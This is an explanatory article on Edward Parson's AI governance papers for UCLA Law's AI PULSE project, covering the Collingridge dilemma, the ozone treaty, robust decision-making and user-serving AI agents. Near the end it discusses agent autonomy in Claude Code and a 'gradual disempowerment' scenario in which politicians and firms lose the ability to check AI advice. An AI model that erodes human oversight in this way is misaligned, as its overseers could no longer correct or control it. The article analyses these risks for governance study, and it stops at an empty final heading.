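# Edward Parson's Writing on AI Governance for UCLA Law's AI PULSE Project

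## Edward Parson and the AI PULSE project

Edward A. (Ted) Parson is a professor of environmental law at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Most of his work concerns the ozone layer, climate change and geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming. From 2017 he also helped lead AI PULSE, a project at UCLA School of Law on the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society and how law and other institutions might govern them. Parson published four AI papers through the project in 2019 and 2020, three of them with co-authors. They cover how a society can govern a technology whose effects nobody can yet foresee, the neglected middle ground between the harms of present systems and a future superintelligence, and whether an AI system could run an economy better than markets do.

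### From the ozone layer to AI

Parson studied physics at the University of Toronto and management science at the University of British Columbia, then earned a doctorate in public policy from Harvard in 1992 with a dissertation on negotiating climate cooperation. His UCLA Law faculty profile, *Edward A. Parson*, lists no law degree, and the AI papers are closer to policy analysis than to legal doctrine. He taught at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government for twelve years and later held a chair at the University of Michigan. Legal Planet announced in *University of Michigan's Ted Parson to Join UCLA Law Faculty* (2012) that he would move to UCLA that July.

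His best-known book, *Protecting the Ozone Layer: Science and Strategy* (2003), is a history of how governments came to cooperate against ozone-destroying chemicals, and it won the International Studies Association's Sprout Award. In 2007 Parson and seven co-authors wrote *Global-Change Scenarios: Their Development and Use* for the US Climate Change Science Program. Scenarios are structured descriptions of uncertain future conditions, made to inform present choices. Climate researchers rely on them because nobody can forecast emissions a century ahead. Geoengineering was even harder to forecast, since no one had yet tried it at scale. Parson and David W. Keith discussed the rules for geoengineering research in a 2013 *Science* article, "End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research".

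Alongside his academic posts, Parson worked or consulted for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. In 1994 he wrote a background study on climate treaties for the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on the consequences of new technology. In a 2016 article on the social control of technological risks, he applied this experience to technology in general, before turning to AI.

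### The grant and the people

PULSE is the Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence, which UCLA Law founded in 2009 to study how scientific findings shape law and policy. It has studied forensic evidence in court and the role of climate science in legal disputes. The AI project began with outside funding from Open Philanthropy, which recommended a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI (Open Philanthropy, 2017, *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*). The money was to pay for two fellows for three years, along with papers, meetings and workshops. UCLA Law's page *The Science of Solid Policy* includes a quotation from Parson welcoming "a much-needed inquiry into the effects of so-called transformative AI". Transformative AI means AI that could change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

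Open Philanthropy separately recommended $776,095 for work led by Parson on the governance of climate engineering, which, like AI, has large and poorly understood effects. The plan was much the same, with one or two fellows for three years, papers, and workshops with policymakers.

UCLA Law's announcement of the grant named Parson and Richard Re, then an assistant professor, as joint heads of the AI project. In February 2019 both signed the project's first publication as co-directors of the "AI Law and Policy Program", together with two fellows, Alicia Solow-Niederman and Elana Zeide. Re was then also co-director of PULSE as a whole, with the law school's dean, Jennifer Mnookin. That March, UCLA Law (2019) still described Re and Parson as jointly overseeing AI PULSE. Two later descriptions name only Parson. In January 2021 the podcast AI and You (2021) introduced him as "director of the AI-PULSE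 project", and his UCLA profile, as of July 2026, says he leads the "AI Pulse program".

### Deep uncertainty and anticipatory governance

The project started from deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes, their probabilities or their value. An insurer pricing fire cover faces milder uncertainty. Nobody knows which house will burn, but past fires give a usable rate, and everyone agrees that a fire is bad.

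In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) traced the uncertainty about AI's effects partly to the technology, since experts disagreed about how fast and in what direction it would advance, and partly to how people would use and respond to it. Even a perfect forecast of the technology would not show how firms and individuals would use new capabilities, how others would adjust, how developers would then change the systems, or how well public institutions would cope. Those institutions would also have to decide, in time to act, which consequences were beneficial and which were harmful.

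Anticipatory governance means preparing rules, institutions and knowledge before a technology's effects are clear. Scholars of technology policy use the term for the kind of work AI PULSE did. Although the term fits their aim, Parson and his co-authors do not use it in the main text of their 2019 introduction, where they write more plainly of "assessing and managing technology-related risks".

### The 2018 workshop

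In May 2018 the project held a workshop titled "AI in Strategic Context". The organisers wanted to study AI by examining who decides to develop, train and deploy a system, what they hope to gain, what resources they have, and how their choices depend on what others do. Profit was only one of the motives they considered. Parson and colleagues pointed out that several leading firms were rich enough to fund research not closely tied to products, that scarce, talented staff had their own ambitions, and that Chinese companies worked under varying degrees of government influence.

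They asked the speakers to turn their talks into papers that people outside their fields could read, and to speculate a little more than they would for their scholarly peers. Seven papers came out in 2019 with the introduction, in which Parson and colleagues explained the project's focus on a middle range of AI impacts.

Three of the papers deal mainly with regulation:

- Grotto drew lessons for AI from the political fight over genetically modified organisms, in which the United States and the European Union arrived at different policies.
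- Marchant argued that AI needed effective governance but was unlikely to get conventional government regulation soon, and proposed "soft law" (standards and commitments that governments do not directly enforce) along with an institution to make up for some of its weaknesses.
- Osoba described "technocultures", linked technical and cultural systems that differ from place to place, and expected them to remain a source of friction between regional regulators.

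The other four are about what AI does to conflict, fairness and political life:

- Sterbenz and Trager used game theory to work out how autonomous weapons affect conflicts and the escalation of crises.
- Ram warned that the pursuit of "one-shot learning", in which a system learns from very few examples, might worsen both bias and opacity, and gave trade secrecy a central role in the harm.
- Panagia argued that algorithms order relations among people and between people and objects, a broader role than the instrument of domination that critics on the left tend to see.
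- Lempert set out two scenarios, one in which large-scale use of AI restricts human agency and one in which it strengthens it, and speculated about which designs of algorithm might push the world towards each.

The work covers a wide range of subjects that have little in common. Parson and his colleagues acknowledged this when they listed the breadth of the field and its many disciplinary languages among the difficulties ahead.

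### The Summer Institute in Edmonton

The project's second large event tried to deal with those difficulties by having people work together. In *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) describe the Summer Institute on AI and Society, which they organised at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton from 21 to 24 July 2019. AI PULSE and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research sponsored it and ran it alongside the latter's summer school on deep learning and reinforcement learning, so that lawyers and social scientists met people building AI systems. About 80 researchers, professionals and advanced students took part.

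On the first day, each expert gave a short briefing on what they thought any informed participant had to know. For example, Rich Sutton explained reinforcement learning, and Elizabeth Joh explained the use of AI in policing. After that, anyone, however junior, could propose a project, and participants chose which proposals they wanted to work on. The twelve proposals led to eight workgroups, which had a day and a half to work and reported to the full meeting every half-day. A few weeks later, they published what they had as "rapid outputs". Parson and his co-organisers called this way of publishing "explicitly half-baked", and the results are best read as openings for discussion.

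Two of the groups happened to give opposite answers to the question of what a developer should do with the many lists of ethical principles for AI then in circulation. One group built a scoring tool. It broke each principle into areas of concern, turned each concern into questions about observable practice, and assigned numbers to the possible answers, which add up to a score for the product. The other group examined the checklist that a European Commission expert group had issued that year and rejected the approach. It argued that checklists work in aviation because people there already know how things go wrong, and nobody yet knows that about AI. It also doubted that a checklist would ever lead a company to abandon an attractive project, which a real ethical filter must sometimes do. The criticism applies at least as strongly to the scoring tool, since a number looks more exact than a tick.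 The tool's makers warned of false precision but defended the tool as a concrete starting point for argument.

A group on navigation apps produced a mock press release for an app that spares drivers mental effort. Existing apps minimise each driver's travel time, and once enough drivers took the same recommended shortcuts, traffic rose on residential streets. Parson and colleagues concluded from the case that institutions often serve purposes that nobody has written into their mission. Armed forces, for instance, have long given young people from poor backgrounds training and a chance to advance. Designers who automate a decision typically have to specify an objective function, the quantity that the system is built to maximise, and they will normally take it from the official mission. The unwritten purposes may then disappear without anyone having decided to give them up.

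The remaining groups worked on these subjects:

- when and why human control over automated decisions is worth its costs in weapons, aviation and medicine;
- an explanation of machine learning without mathematics, for readers such as judges and journalists;
- whether AI could do the work of a government policy analyst, where the group thought that systems could largely take over the gathering and summarising of information but not the personal side of advising a minister;
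- the meaning of agency, in a set of short essays from several disciplines;
- whether AI could bring large gains in liberty and equality, and under what technical and economic conditions.

Parson wrote up the last of these with Robert Lempert, Ben Armstrong, Evan Crothers, Chad DeChant and Nick Novelli. The group favoured systems that perform acceptably across many possible futures and sets of values, and that serve their users without regard to their developers' interests. They recognised that such systems might not fit the business models of the companies then developing AI.

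### After 2020

Parson's paper on Max, an imagined AI that runs an economy, appeared on 11 February 2020. It is the last item on AI in the bibliography on his UCLA profile. The project's output stopped at about the same time. All 18 AI PULSE papers under *The Program on Understanding Law, Science, and Evidence (PULSE)* in eScholarship, the University of California's open archive, are from 2019 and 2020. The grant was meant to pay for fellows for three years from 2017, so the money may have run out.

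UCLA Law's PULSE page still linked to the AI PULSE website in August 2026, but the school's work on AI has moved elsewhere. In *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*, UCLA Law credits much of that work to the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy, founded in 2020, and mentions neither PULSE nor Parson. The old papers still have readers. eScholarship (2025) counted 557 requests for Marchant's paper on soft law between January and April 2025, against 82 for the introduction to the 2018 workshop papers. Archive requests are a weak measure of influence, but a gap that size suggests that readers are more interested in the regulatory proposal than in the project's general approach.

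Parson discussed AI in two episodes of *AI and You*, on 11 and 18 January 2021. The conversation covered bias, the use of AI in law, regulation and his work on AI's longer-term consequences. His listed publications since then are on climate and geoengineering, including a 2024 review of solar geoengineering written with Keith. His published writing on AI therefore predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

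His public statements in 2025 were also about the climate. In April he wrote *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger* (2025) for Legal Planet. The climate scientist Alan Robock circulated it and agreed with all of it except the claim that the harmful side effects are small and well understood. In November the host of the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) named AI among Parson's subjects, but the episode was about solar geoengineering. Parson said the plausible ways it might come about lie between two extremes, a harmonious agreement among all nations and a great power acting with no regard for anyone else. He and his co-authors had chosen their AI subject in much the same way, by looking between two extremes.

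## Governing a technology before its effects are known

Parson's AI papers start from a problem that the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time a society understands a technology's harms, it may no longer be able to do much about them. Collingridge drew mainly on nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), Parson tested this knowledge-control dilemma against how governments had handled such risks in the decades since.

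### The dilemma, premise by premise

In Parson's account, the argument runs as follows:

1. To control a risk well, a society has to know what the risk is, which activities cause it and what would reduce it.
2. It also needs the capacity to act, which takes technical skill, competent administrators, legal authority and political support.
3. While a technology is young, its form keeps changing. Its effects depend on how people later use it and adjust to it, so the knowledge is missing.
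4. Wide use reveals the effects, but it also creates groups with an interest in keeping the technology going.
5. A society therefore lacks the knowledge to act early and the power to act late.

Donald Ludwig, Ray Hilborn and Carl Walters reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by considering resources such as fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable. Political pressure pushes officials to resolve that uncertainty in favour of a larger catch, so overfishing continues despite laws against it. They attributed the problem to uncertainty more than to timing.

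### Why Parson calls it a tension

Taken literally, the dilemma means that no society can control technological risks. Parson rejected that reading because the United States and other industrial democracies had cut a great deal of pollution. He argued that the weak point was the third premise, because a new technology does not necessarily bring a new kind of risk. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," he wrote. A new engine, for example, still burns fuel, and chemists already know what comes out of the exhaust.

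The fourth premise is also less final than it looks. Opponents of regulation often win at first, but their arguments become harder to make. As sources of pollution multiply, it is harder to claim that each is too small to matter, and as engineers improve the equipment, it is harder to claim that controls cost too much. Countries began to clean up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. Parson added that this pattern counts as success only if the environment can tolerate the delay.

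Societies can also control a technology well even when its risks are poorly understood. Engineers cannot fully calculate how a nuclear plant might fail, but they can build in several layers of protection. Competent organisations run a fairly small number of plants, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety as such. Parson counted nuclear power among the successes, despite its reputation. The worst accident, at Chernobyl in 1986, killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and he used an estimate of about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. Pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010. On these figures, the United States would save lives by replacing its coal plants with Soviet reactors, even if it had three accidents like Chernobyl every year. This comparison counts only deaths, not the land that people had to abandon. Parson also warned that a few decades may be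 too short to judge a rare catastrophe, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material for weapons remained serious risks.

Parson treated dangerous scientific research separately. Some experts feared a catastrophe from the first gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, from later work to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals, and from new particle colliders. Nobody could put a reliable probability on any of these. But moratoria on the two biological lines of work were feasible while experts studied the danger, because public agencies fund much of the research and the scientists know one another. The gene-splicing and collider experiments went ahead without catastrophe, which Parson allowed might show good management or good luck.

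### What makes some risks harder

Risks have been harder to manage when scientists had to discover how they cause harm. Smog from car exhaust, acid rain and the build-up of pesticides in animals all came from products or processes that were already in wide use when scientists worked out the damage. Sincere scientific doubt then mixed with doubt that the industries under threat had reason to encourage.

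Harm that depends mainly on how people respond to a technology is also hard to govern. Even a more efficient car leads people to drive more, which can undo up to a third of the fuel saving. With smartphones or the genetic enhancement of children, most of the risk comes from users' choices. A ban on the technology would block good uses along with bad ones, and rules against particular uses are hard to enforce and may restrict liberty.

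Some technologies are also so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. Parson put AI in this group, with nanotechnology, synthetic biology and climate engineering. People argue about each of these as if it were one thing, and a law written around the name can cover the wrong activities. For example, researchers easily avoided clumsy bans on cloning through small technical advances. AI also presents the previous difficulty, because its effects depend heavily on how people use it.

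Parson expected such risks to become more common and proposed ways to improve both knowledge and control of them. He wanted risk assessments to include harms that scientists cannot yet test, consider how people might want to use a new capability, and state how uncertain each claim was. He also wanted governments to act before they knew exactly which rules were right, and in some cases to restrict research itself. Because rules based on weak knowledge will often be wrong, officials would need to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect them. Legislatures would also have to let expert agencies decide part of what a rule covers.

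Parson acknowledged that regulating a technology early would shift power from elected bodies to experts, require some means of redress for regulated companies, and end the presumption that researchers may proceed unless someone shows a compelling reason to stop them. To show why it might still be necessary, he pointed to gene-editing kits that cost about $200. Once thousands of hobbyists can design microbes at home, he argued, a government that has not already intervened can only hope for the best. His own analysis doesn't support so stark a choice, since he had also discussed controls on use, which are difficult but can still help. An early rule may also be hard to loosen if it gains defenders, such as established firms that it protects from competition.

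### The ozone case

Parson's own research includes a case in which a hard problem proved solvable. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams and aerosol sprays because these chemicals do not burn and have low toxicity. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. S. Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs destroys the high-altitude ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. By then a large industry depended on CFCs, much as Collingridge would have predicted. Producers and users tried to discredit the hypothesis, as Falkner recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005).

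Ten years of deadlock followed. In *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an essay for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Parson (2002) traced much of it to ignorance about remedies. In 1979 the research organisation RAND and a National Academy of Sciences committee each studied how far the United States could cut its CFC use. RAND put the limit at 25 per cent and the committee at 50 per cent, whatever the price. Both studies drew on industry surveys and interviews, and advocates of larger cuts did not know enough about the technology to rebut the industry's claims. Meanwhile DuPont, the largest producer, spent some $70 million on research into substitutes in the second half of the 1970s.

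In 1985 scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The next year DuPont said it would support an international cap on the growth of CFC emissions, which broke the industry's united front. Many observers suspected that DuPont hoped to capture the market for replacements. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut CFC use by half.

That first target was modest, but it gave companies that used CFCs a reason to cooperate, because they now had to reduce their dependence on the chemicals and needed help. Late in 1988 the treaty's organisers set up an expert panel on technology and recruited engineers from these companies. Until 1990 they excluded CFC producers, whom negotiators mistrusted after years of obstruction. The engineers worked in groups on refrigeration, solvents, foams and other uses. Parson thought the groups were reliable because their members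 knew enough to catch one another's exaggerations and came from firms with conflicting interests. The panel repeatedly reported that faster cuts were possible, governments tightened the treaty, and within 15 years the regime had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

In Collingridge's dilemma, people learn about a technology's effects when it is already becoming hard to control. In the ozone case, by contrast, a limited rule came first and brought out technical knowledge that made stricter rules possible.

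Falkner gives the companies a larger role. Governments never seriously considered looking for substitutes themselves, so the firms' choices did much to set the speed and direction of later controls. The two accounts are compatible, since the treaty created the demand for substitutes and the firms decided how to meet it. But relying on the firms had a drawback. Producers rushed to expand production of HCFC-22, a related chemical that does less damage to ozone, although scientists warned as early as 1988 that it might soon prove unacceptable. Officials were eager to get replacements on the market and largely ignored the warnings.

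### Three reasons to expect more trouble from AI

In the introduction to the 2018 workshop papers, Parson and colleagues gave three reasons why AI would probably be harder to govern than earlier contentious technologies:

- **It is weakly defined.** Parson had already made this point in 2016. Legislators normally need a workable definition before they can regulate something, as Parson and colleagues noted in their account of the Summer Institute.
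- **It is foundational.** Like electricity or the steam engine, AI can transform other technologies. It can also speed up scientific research, so that many fields change quickly at once.
- **It is opaque.** Even experts find it difficult to explain how many deep-learning systems work. Two prominent researchers had compared the state of the field to alchemy.

Of these problems, opacity may most weaken Parson's earlier optimism. Regulators coped with new engines because they understood combustion. If even the designers of an AI system do not understand how it works, regulators have no such knowledge to use. The problem of definition is easier to avoid, because a law can govern hiring or medical diagnosis without defining AI. But such a law usually comes after people have started using AI for that purpose, so the problem of acting late remains.

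### Scenarios and backcasting

In 2016, Parson called for disciplined speculation but did not specify how to do it. For the AI papers, he and his co-authors drew on methods they knew from environmental and energy policy to address this.

Participants in a scenario exercise work out what they would do in each of several futures, without having to agree on which is most likely. Parson and colleagues recommended the method for AI but cautioned that it cannot remove deep uncertainty. Lempert's *Bezos World Or Levelers*, one of the workshop papers, is a clear example. It describes fundamentally different worlds because Lempert thought that much of the policy debate merely extended current trends and asked how to manage their drawbacks. In *Max*, Parson (2020) similarly imagined an AI that runs an economy, presenting it as a thought experiment and explicitly not a forecast. Partnership on AI's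 *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* continues the approach, describing a workshop for unions, industry and civil society built around slow-change and fast-change versions of 2030.

Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works backward to what it would require. In *Could AI Drive Transformative Social Progress?*, Parson, Lempert and colleagues (2019) credited the method to John Robinson, who developed it for energy planning in the early 1980s. They worked backward from the gains in liberty and equality that their Edmonton workgroup had considered, on the condition that democratic institutions stay intact. A forecast based on the AI industry's direction in 2019 would hardly have pointed to such a future.

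Lempert, Welburn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* that although people want different futures, imagining those futures is still useful if it turns up near-term policies that fit many of them. Their report covers a workshop that RAND held in June 2024 and lists Parson's 2019 work with colleagues among its foundations. Twelve participants, including two former members of Congress, imagined themselves in 2045. One scenario had direct democracy and local production, and in the other AI-augmented and ordinary people lived in harmony. The participants also studied how earlier technologies had affected work, growth and monopoly, to keep their speculation realistic.

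The workshop is weak evidence that the method works. Most participants already had ties to RAND or its partner, and the organisers wrote or adapted the scenarios. Lempert and colleagues recommended that future workshops begin with the participants' own scenarios and include a formal test of whether the history helps. Lempert also co-wrote the 2019 paper, so the workshop continued that work but isn't evidence that others had taken it up independently.

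### Robust decision-making

Lempert's main contribution was robust decision-making (RDM), the method behind the Edmonton workgroup's preference for systems that perform acceptably across many possible futures. He had worked on related ideas for climate policy since the 1990s. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) cites his 1996 article with Schlesinger and Bankes on how to limit climate change without knowing the costs or benefits.

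A small example with invented payoffs shows how RDM differs from the usual approach:

| | First future | Second future |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | −80 |
| Option B | 40 | 30 |

The usual approach compares expected values, which are averages weighted by probability. If the first future has probability *p*, option A is worth 180*p* − 80 on average and option B is worth 10*p* + 30. A is better only if *p* is above 110/170, or about 65 per cent. An analyst who believes *p* is 70 per cent will choose A (46 against 37) and one who believes it is 60 per cent will choose B (36 against 28), but under deep uncertainty nobody can say which analyst is right.

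With RDM, decision-makers avoid the argument about *p* by looking for an option that is acceptable in both futures. If they cannot tolerate a loss, they choose B, which gives up 60 points in the first future but avoids the loss of 80 in the second. The method still depends on judgment, because someone has to decide which futures to consider and what counts as acceptable. If the minimum acceptable result were 35 points, neither option would qualify.

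Parson and colleagues conjectured that AI systems built on RDM would handle conflicting values better. They wrote that virtually all automated systems maximise a single objective function. RDM can be robust to uncertainty about goals as well as about the world. Suppose the two columns of the table represent two groups of people, and the numbers show how good each group considers the result. A system that adds up the scores and gives the first group enough weight will choose A, even though the second group finds it terrible. An RDM system will choose B, which both groups can accept.

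They called this hopeful speculation. It leaves designers with the difficult choices of whose values get a column and how to compare one group's score with another's. A small group that rates every option except its favourite at −80 could block every compromise.

Some of the techniques the conjecture needs already exist. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) surveys a way for a system to plan when it does not know exactly how likely an action is to lead to a given result. The planner considers a set of possible probabilities and assumes that an adversary may pick among them. This covers uncertainty about how the world works, but the conjecture also requires a way to handle uncertainty about values. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) comes closer to providing one. It follows the computer scientist Stuart Russell in treating an AI system as a decision-maker that is uncertain about human values.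 It also criticises earlier work for paying too little attention to how a deployed system's results vary under different conditions and different accounts of what people value. Researchers could test the 2019 conjecture directly by building two systems for the same task, one that maximises a single score and one that uses RDM, and asking people with conflicting values to judge the results.

### The decisions of developers

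The 2018 workshop focused on who develops AI and why. Parson used the same logic in his work on ozone, where he explained the engineers' cooperation by what their employers stood to gain. This approach guards against taking a developer's stated purpose at face value. In February 2019, Parson and colleagues observed that one major AI developer was a non-profit committed to social benefit, and that it was not yet clear what this commitment meant in practice. By September, Parson and colleagues were citing OpenAI as a cautionary example because it had reorganised as a for-profit company after failing to raise enough money as a non-profit.

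### How far the environmental comparison goes

Scholars disagree about whether the ozone treaty is a good model even for climate change. *Just Say No to Greenhouse Gas Emissions Targets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the treaty can guide policy only on problems that share its crucial features, and that climate change does not share them. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) challenges the belief that science drives policy. In 2002, Parson doubted that governments could apply ozone policy wholesale to greenhouse gases, but he thought they could copy its expert panels for separate pieces of the problem, such as steelmaking or household appliances.

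AI lacks more of the features that helped with ozone. Scientists could measure chlorine and ozone, and the public understood the main danger, skin cancer. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that almost everyone in industrialised countries knows someone who has died of cancer. There is no agreed unit for measuring a loss of privacy or a shift in political power, and people may disagree about whether a given change is a harm.

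CFCs and AI are more alike in their number of producers. Thirteen CFC makers founded the industry's joint testing programmes in 1987 and 1988, and a limited number of large organisations likewise account for most of the important advances in AI. But people can copy a published AI model as a file, which nobody could do with a chemical plant. The comparison is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator still works with a different coolant, but no replacement for AI offers the same range of services without the risks. So governments could aim to eliminate CFCs, but they have to weigh AI's benefits and harms one use at a time.

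The expert panels might transfer better than the treaty. Parson's conditions for them were that the problem be narrow, the experts have opposing interests, and no firm's competitive position depend heavily on the outcome. He left gas turbines off his list of suitable climate topics because greater efficiency could give one manufacturer a decisive advantage. By the same reasoning, a panel on how to build more capable AI would probably fail, since rival developers would withhold what they knew. Safety testing is a more promising subject, because the CFC makers shared their work on the toxicity of new chemicals even while competing to sell them.

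## The middle range between present harms and superintelligence

AI has too many possible effects for one project to study them all. In their introduction to the 2018 workshop papers, Parson and colleagues sorted most existing work on those effects into two clusters and chose to study the gap between them.

The larger cluster covered AI systems already in use or close to it. Lawyers asked who should pay when a self-driving car or a medical system causes harm. Other researchers studied racial and gender bias in algorithms, the loss of privacy when companies combine large datasets, and whether people can get an explanation for an automated decision. The smaller cluster covered existential risk, meaning threats to human survival or autonomy from superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) or from a "singularity" after which AI controls its own further progress. Fewer scholars worked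 on this, but it got so much press coverage that researchers concerned with immediate harms at first struggled for equal attention.

Parson and his co-authors considered both present harms and superintelligence important. They focused on the middle range because others were already doing excellent work on those two subjects, and because their own knowledge of law and earlier technologies seemed more useful in the middle range. In the paper's abstract, they also suggested that effects in this range might matter most, given how likely and large they were and how much early action could change them, but they gave no estimates to support this.

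Their explanation for the gap is more convincing. Researchers on present harms have records to examine. Researchers on superintelligence can stipulate what the machine is like and deduce what follows, if they assume the technology will matter more than social and political conditions. Neither method works well for the middle range. Introducing the Summer Institute papers, Parson and colleagues added, "to be a little glib", that philosophers and technical AI researchers enjoy elegant theory, while most other disciplines frown on speculation. If they were right, the shortage of research is weak evidence about how important the middle range is.

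### Boundaries and forms

Most AI products in 2019 supported or replaced decisions that someone, such as a driver, pharmacist, court or company, was already making. Parson and colleagues regarded this as a historical accident, since firms begin with what they can easily sell. In their definition, AI enters the middle range when its scale or scope goes beyond the decisions that existing actors make. It leaves that range when it becomes self-directed and people no longer substantially control its development and use.

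Within those limits, they expected AI to take three forms:

- **Familiar work on a much larger scale.** AI could take over parts of what legislatures, agencies, courts or election authorities do. The cost and quality of public services would change, but so might citizens' legal rights.
- **Control over outcomes that nobody now decides.** Prices, for example, emerge from many separate transactions. An AI that coordinated economic activity on a larger scale than any firm could make them a matter of deliberate choice, a possibility that Parson later explored in *Max*.
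- **Actions that nobody now performs.** Some may be beyond what any person can imagine or perceive. None of the paper's examples clearly belongs here, which is perhaps unavoidable.

Navigation apps are a modest example of how a present product could grow into the middle range. The navigation group at the Summer Institute looked beyond apps for individual drivers to a future system that would coordinate traffic signals with private, public and self-driving vehicles. Someone would then have to decide which travellers get priority. Parson and colleagues noted that the design could also affect town budgets, because some local governments depend on traffic fines.

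The 2019 introduction gives more dramatic examples. AI might shift power among individuals, companies and states, or give its owners new ways to influence people. Deepfakes, realistic fabricated recordings, might undermine the shared beliefs that democracies depend on. Parson and colleagues did not presume that the effects of AI would be mostly harmful, and they expected the first effects of commercial AI to be mainly good because customers generally buy what they want. That reasoning does not cover people outside the transaction, or AI that a government uses on its citizens.

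### Following one mechanism

Researchers can also use the concept to trace a single mechanism from a present harm to a much larger change. When a company automates one job, the worker loses their income, and existing employment law and welfare programmes can address the loss. If AI takes over most jobs, a society has to find another way to distribute income, and perhaps political power.

Influence over people can grow in the same way. Parson and his co-authors started from the targeted political messages of 2016 and imagined stronger tools that could promote healthier living, civic virtue or obedience. They also mentioned AI psychotherapy, new religions and cults, and cited another researcher's warning of "robust totalitarianism".

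Such extrapolation can easily go wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out that the predicted use of AI to manipulate elections has not happened, while harm from AI companions and flattering chatbots surprised most observers. The 2019 list does fairly well by this standard because it included psychological influence outside politics, but it was broad enough that something on it was likely to come true.

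### AI that works for its users

The Edmonton workgroup on liberty and equality tried to describe a good outcome in as much detail as other writers gave to disasters. Its paper on social progress, by Parson and colleagues, begins with a historical comparison from the scholars Albert Hirschman and Elizabeth Anderson. Early supporters of market capitalism expected it to make people more equal as well as freer, because it weakened aristocratic rank, but industrial economies of scale then concentrated capital in a few hands. The workgroup asked whether AI could revive the original hope.

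They thought much depended on whom AI systems serve. Amazon, Facebook, Google and Uber used algorithms in dealings with people who had far less bargaining power and could not see what the systems were optimising. The workgroup inferred, partly from common sense, that the systems put the companies' interests first. They proposed several alternatives:

- A personal agent would serve one individual. It could bargain over purchases, rent out the owner's idle car, explain legal rights, advise on voting and act as a coach.
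- A group agent would serve people with a shared interest. Drivers could have one that negotiates with several ride companies, and with the passengers' own agents.
- A public agent would carry out some administrative functions of the state. Citizens would set its aims, watch the results and adjust its objective function, much as a legislature directs a regulatory agency.

They also imagined AI systems that would run factories, apartment buildings or public transport, and perhaps own themselves. Such a system would need a purpose broad enough to let it adapt, but not so broad that a transit system could switch to making adult films.

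A trustworthy personal agent would have to pursue its user's interests even when it was unsure what they were, and contain no back door for its maker or the state. It would also have to distinguish lasting interests from passing impulses, and ask for help when it could not. The workgroup compared it to a wise parent or friend, except that the user would keep the final say. This role makes the agent's loyalty harder to verify. When an agent talks its user out of a purchase, the user may not know whether it is giving good advice or steering the sale to another business.

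Loyalty would have limits too. The agent should refuse to help with crimes, so it would need to work out whether a user looking for a secluded spot is planning a picnic or a murder. In negotiations, the workgroup wanted agents to share gains fairly, avoid shifting costs onto outsiders and give up aggressive tactics, even when those tactics would win. Such an agent will sometimes get its user a worse deal, so people might prefer a less scrupulous one unless the same rules bind everyone.

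Developers of such systems would not become very rich, so the workgroup looked for other ways to pay for them. Donations, crowdfunding and open-source volunteers might support the first ones. Subscriptions, cooperatives or openly disclosed transaction fees could fund them later. The workgroup ruled out advertising, but transaction fees have a milder version of the same problem, because the provider earns more when users buy more. A bolder proposal was for a company to compete ruthlessly at first, under a binding commitment to license its technology freely after a set period.

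Parson and his co-authors expected determined resistance from incumbents, who could offer attractive systems at a loss until the newcomers failed. Investors in the newcomers might also distort their aims. Governments could help by strengthening competition law or by giving people property rights over their data. Even so, the plan relies on donors and volunteers to challenge some of the world's richest companies. Parson and his co-authors called their ideas speculative, incomplete and under-specified, and stressed that the ideas came from "just two days of discussions".

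### When people stop checking

Any agent that acts for someone raises the question of how much control that person keeps. In 2019, Parson and colleagues conceded that the practical extent of human control "may be ambiguous" and that the details matter a lot.

Claude Code, an AI agent from Anthropic that writes and runs code, is a well-documented case from 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that, among the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it proceed without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. Experienced users did this more often, but they also interrupted more. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's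 Claude Code* reports that, on complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic later put average use at 20 hours a week, far too much for most people to check every step.

These users are giving up approval of each action, but they still control the agent by watching its work and stopping it when something looks wrong, and they may be doing this more skilfully. This looser standard of control is reasonable here because most of the agent's actions were low-risk and reversible, and a programmer can test the finished code. It would be much less reassuring where a mistake is permanent or the user cannot recognise one.

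*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how that could happen in government. Politicians might come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. They could still vote against the advice, but they might have no independent way of knowing when they should. In business, a company that insists on strict human oversight could lose to competitors that don't. Besides the formal right to refuse what an AI proposes, people in charge therefore need to be able to judge the proposal and reject it without putting themselves at a serious disadvantage.

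### Losing control without a rebellion

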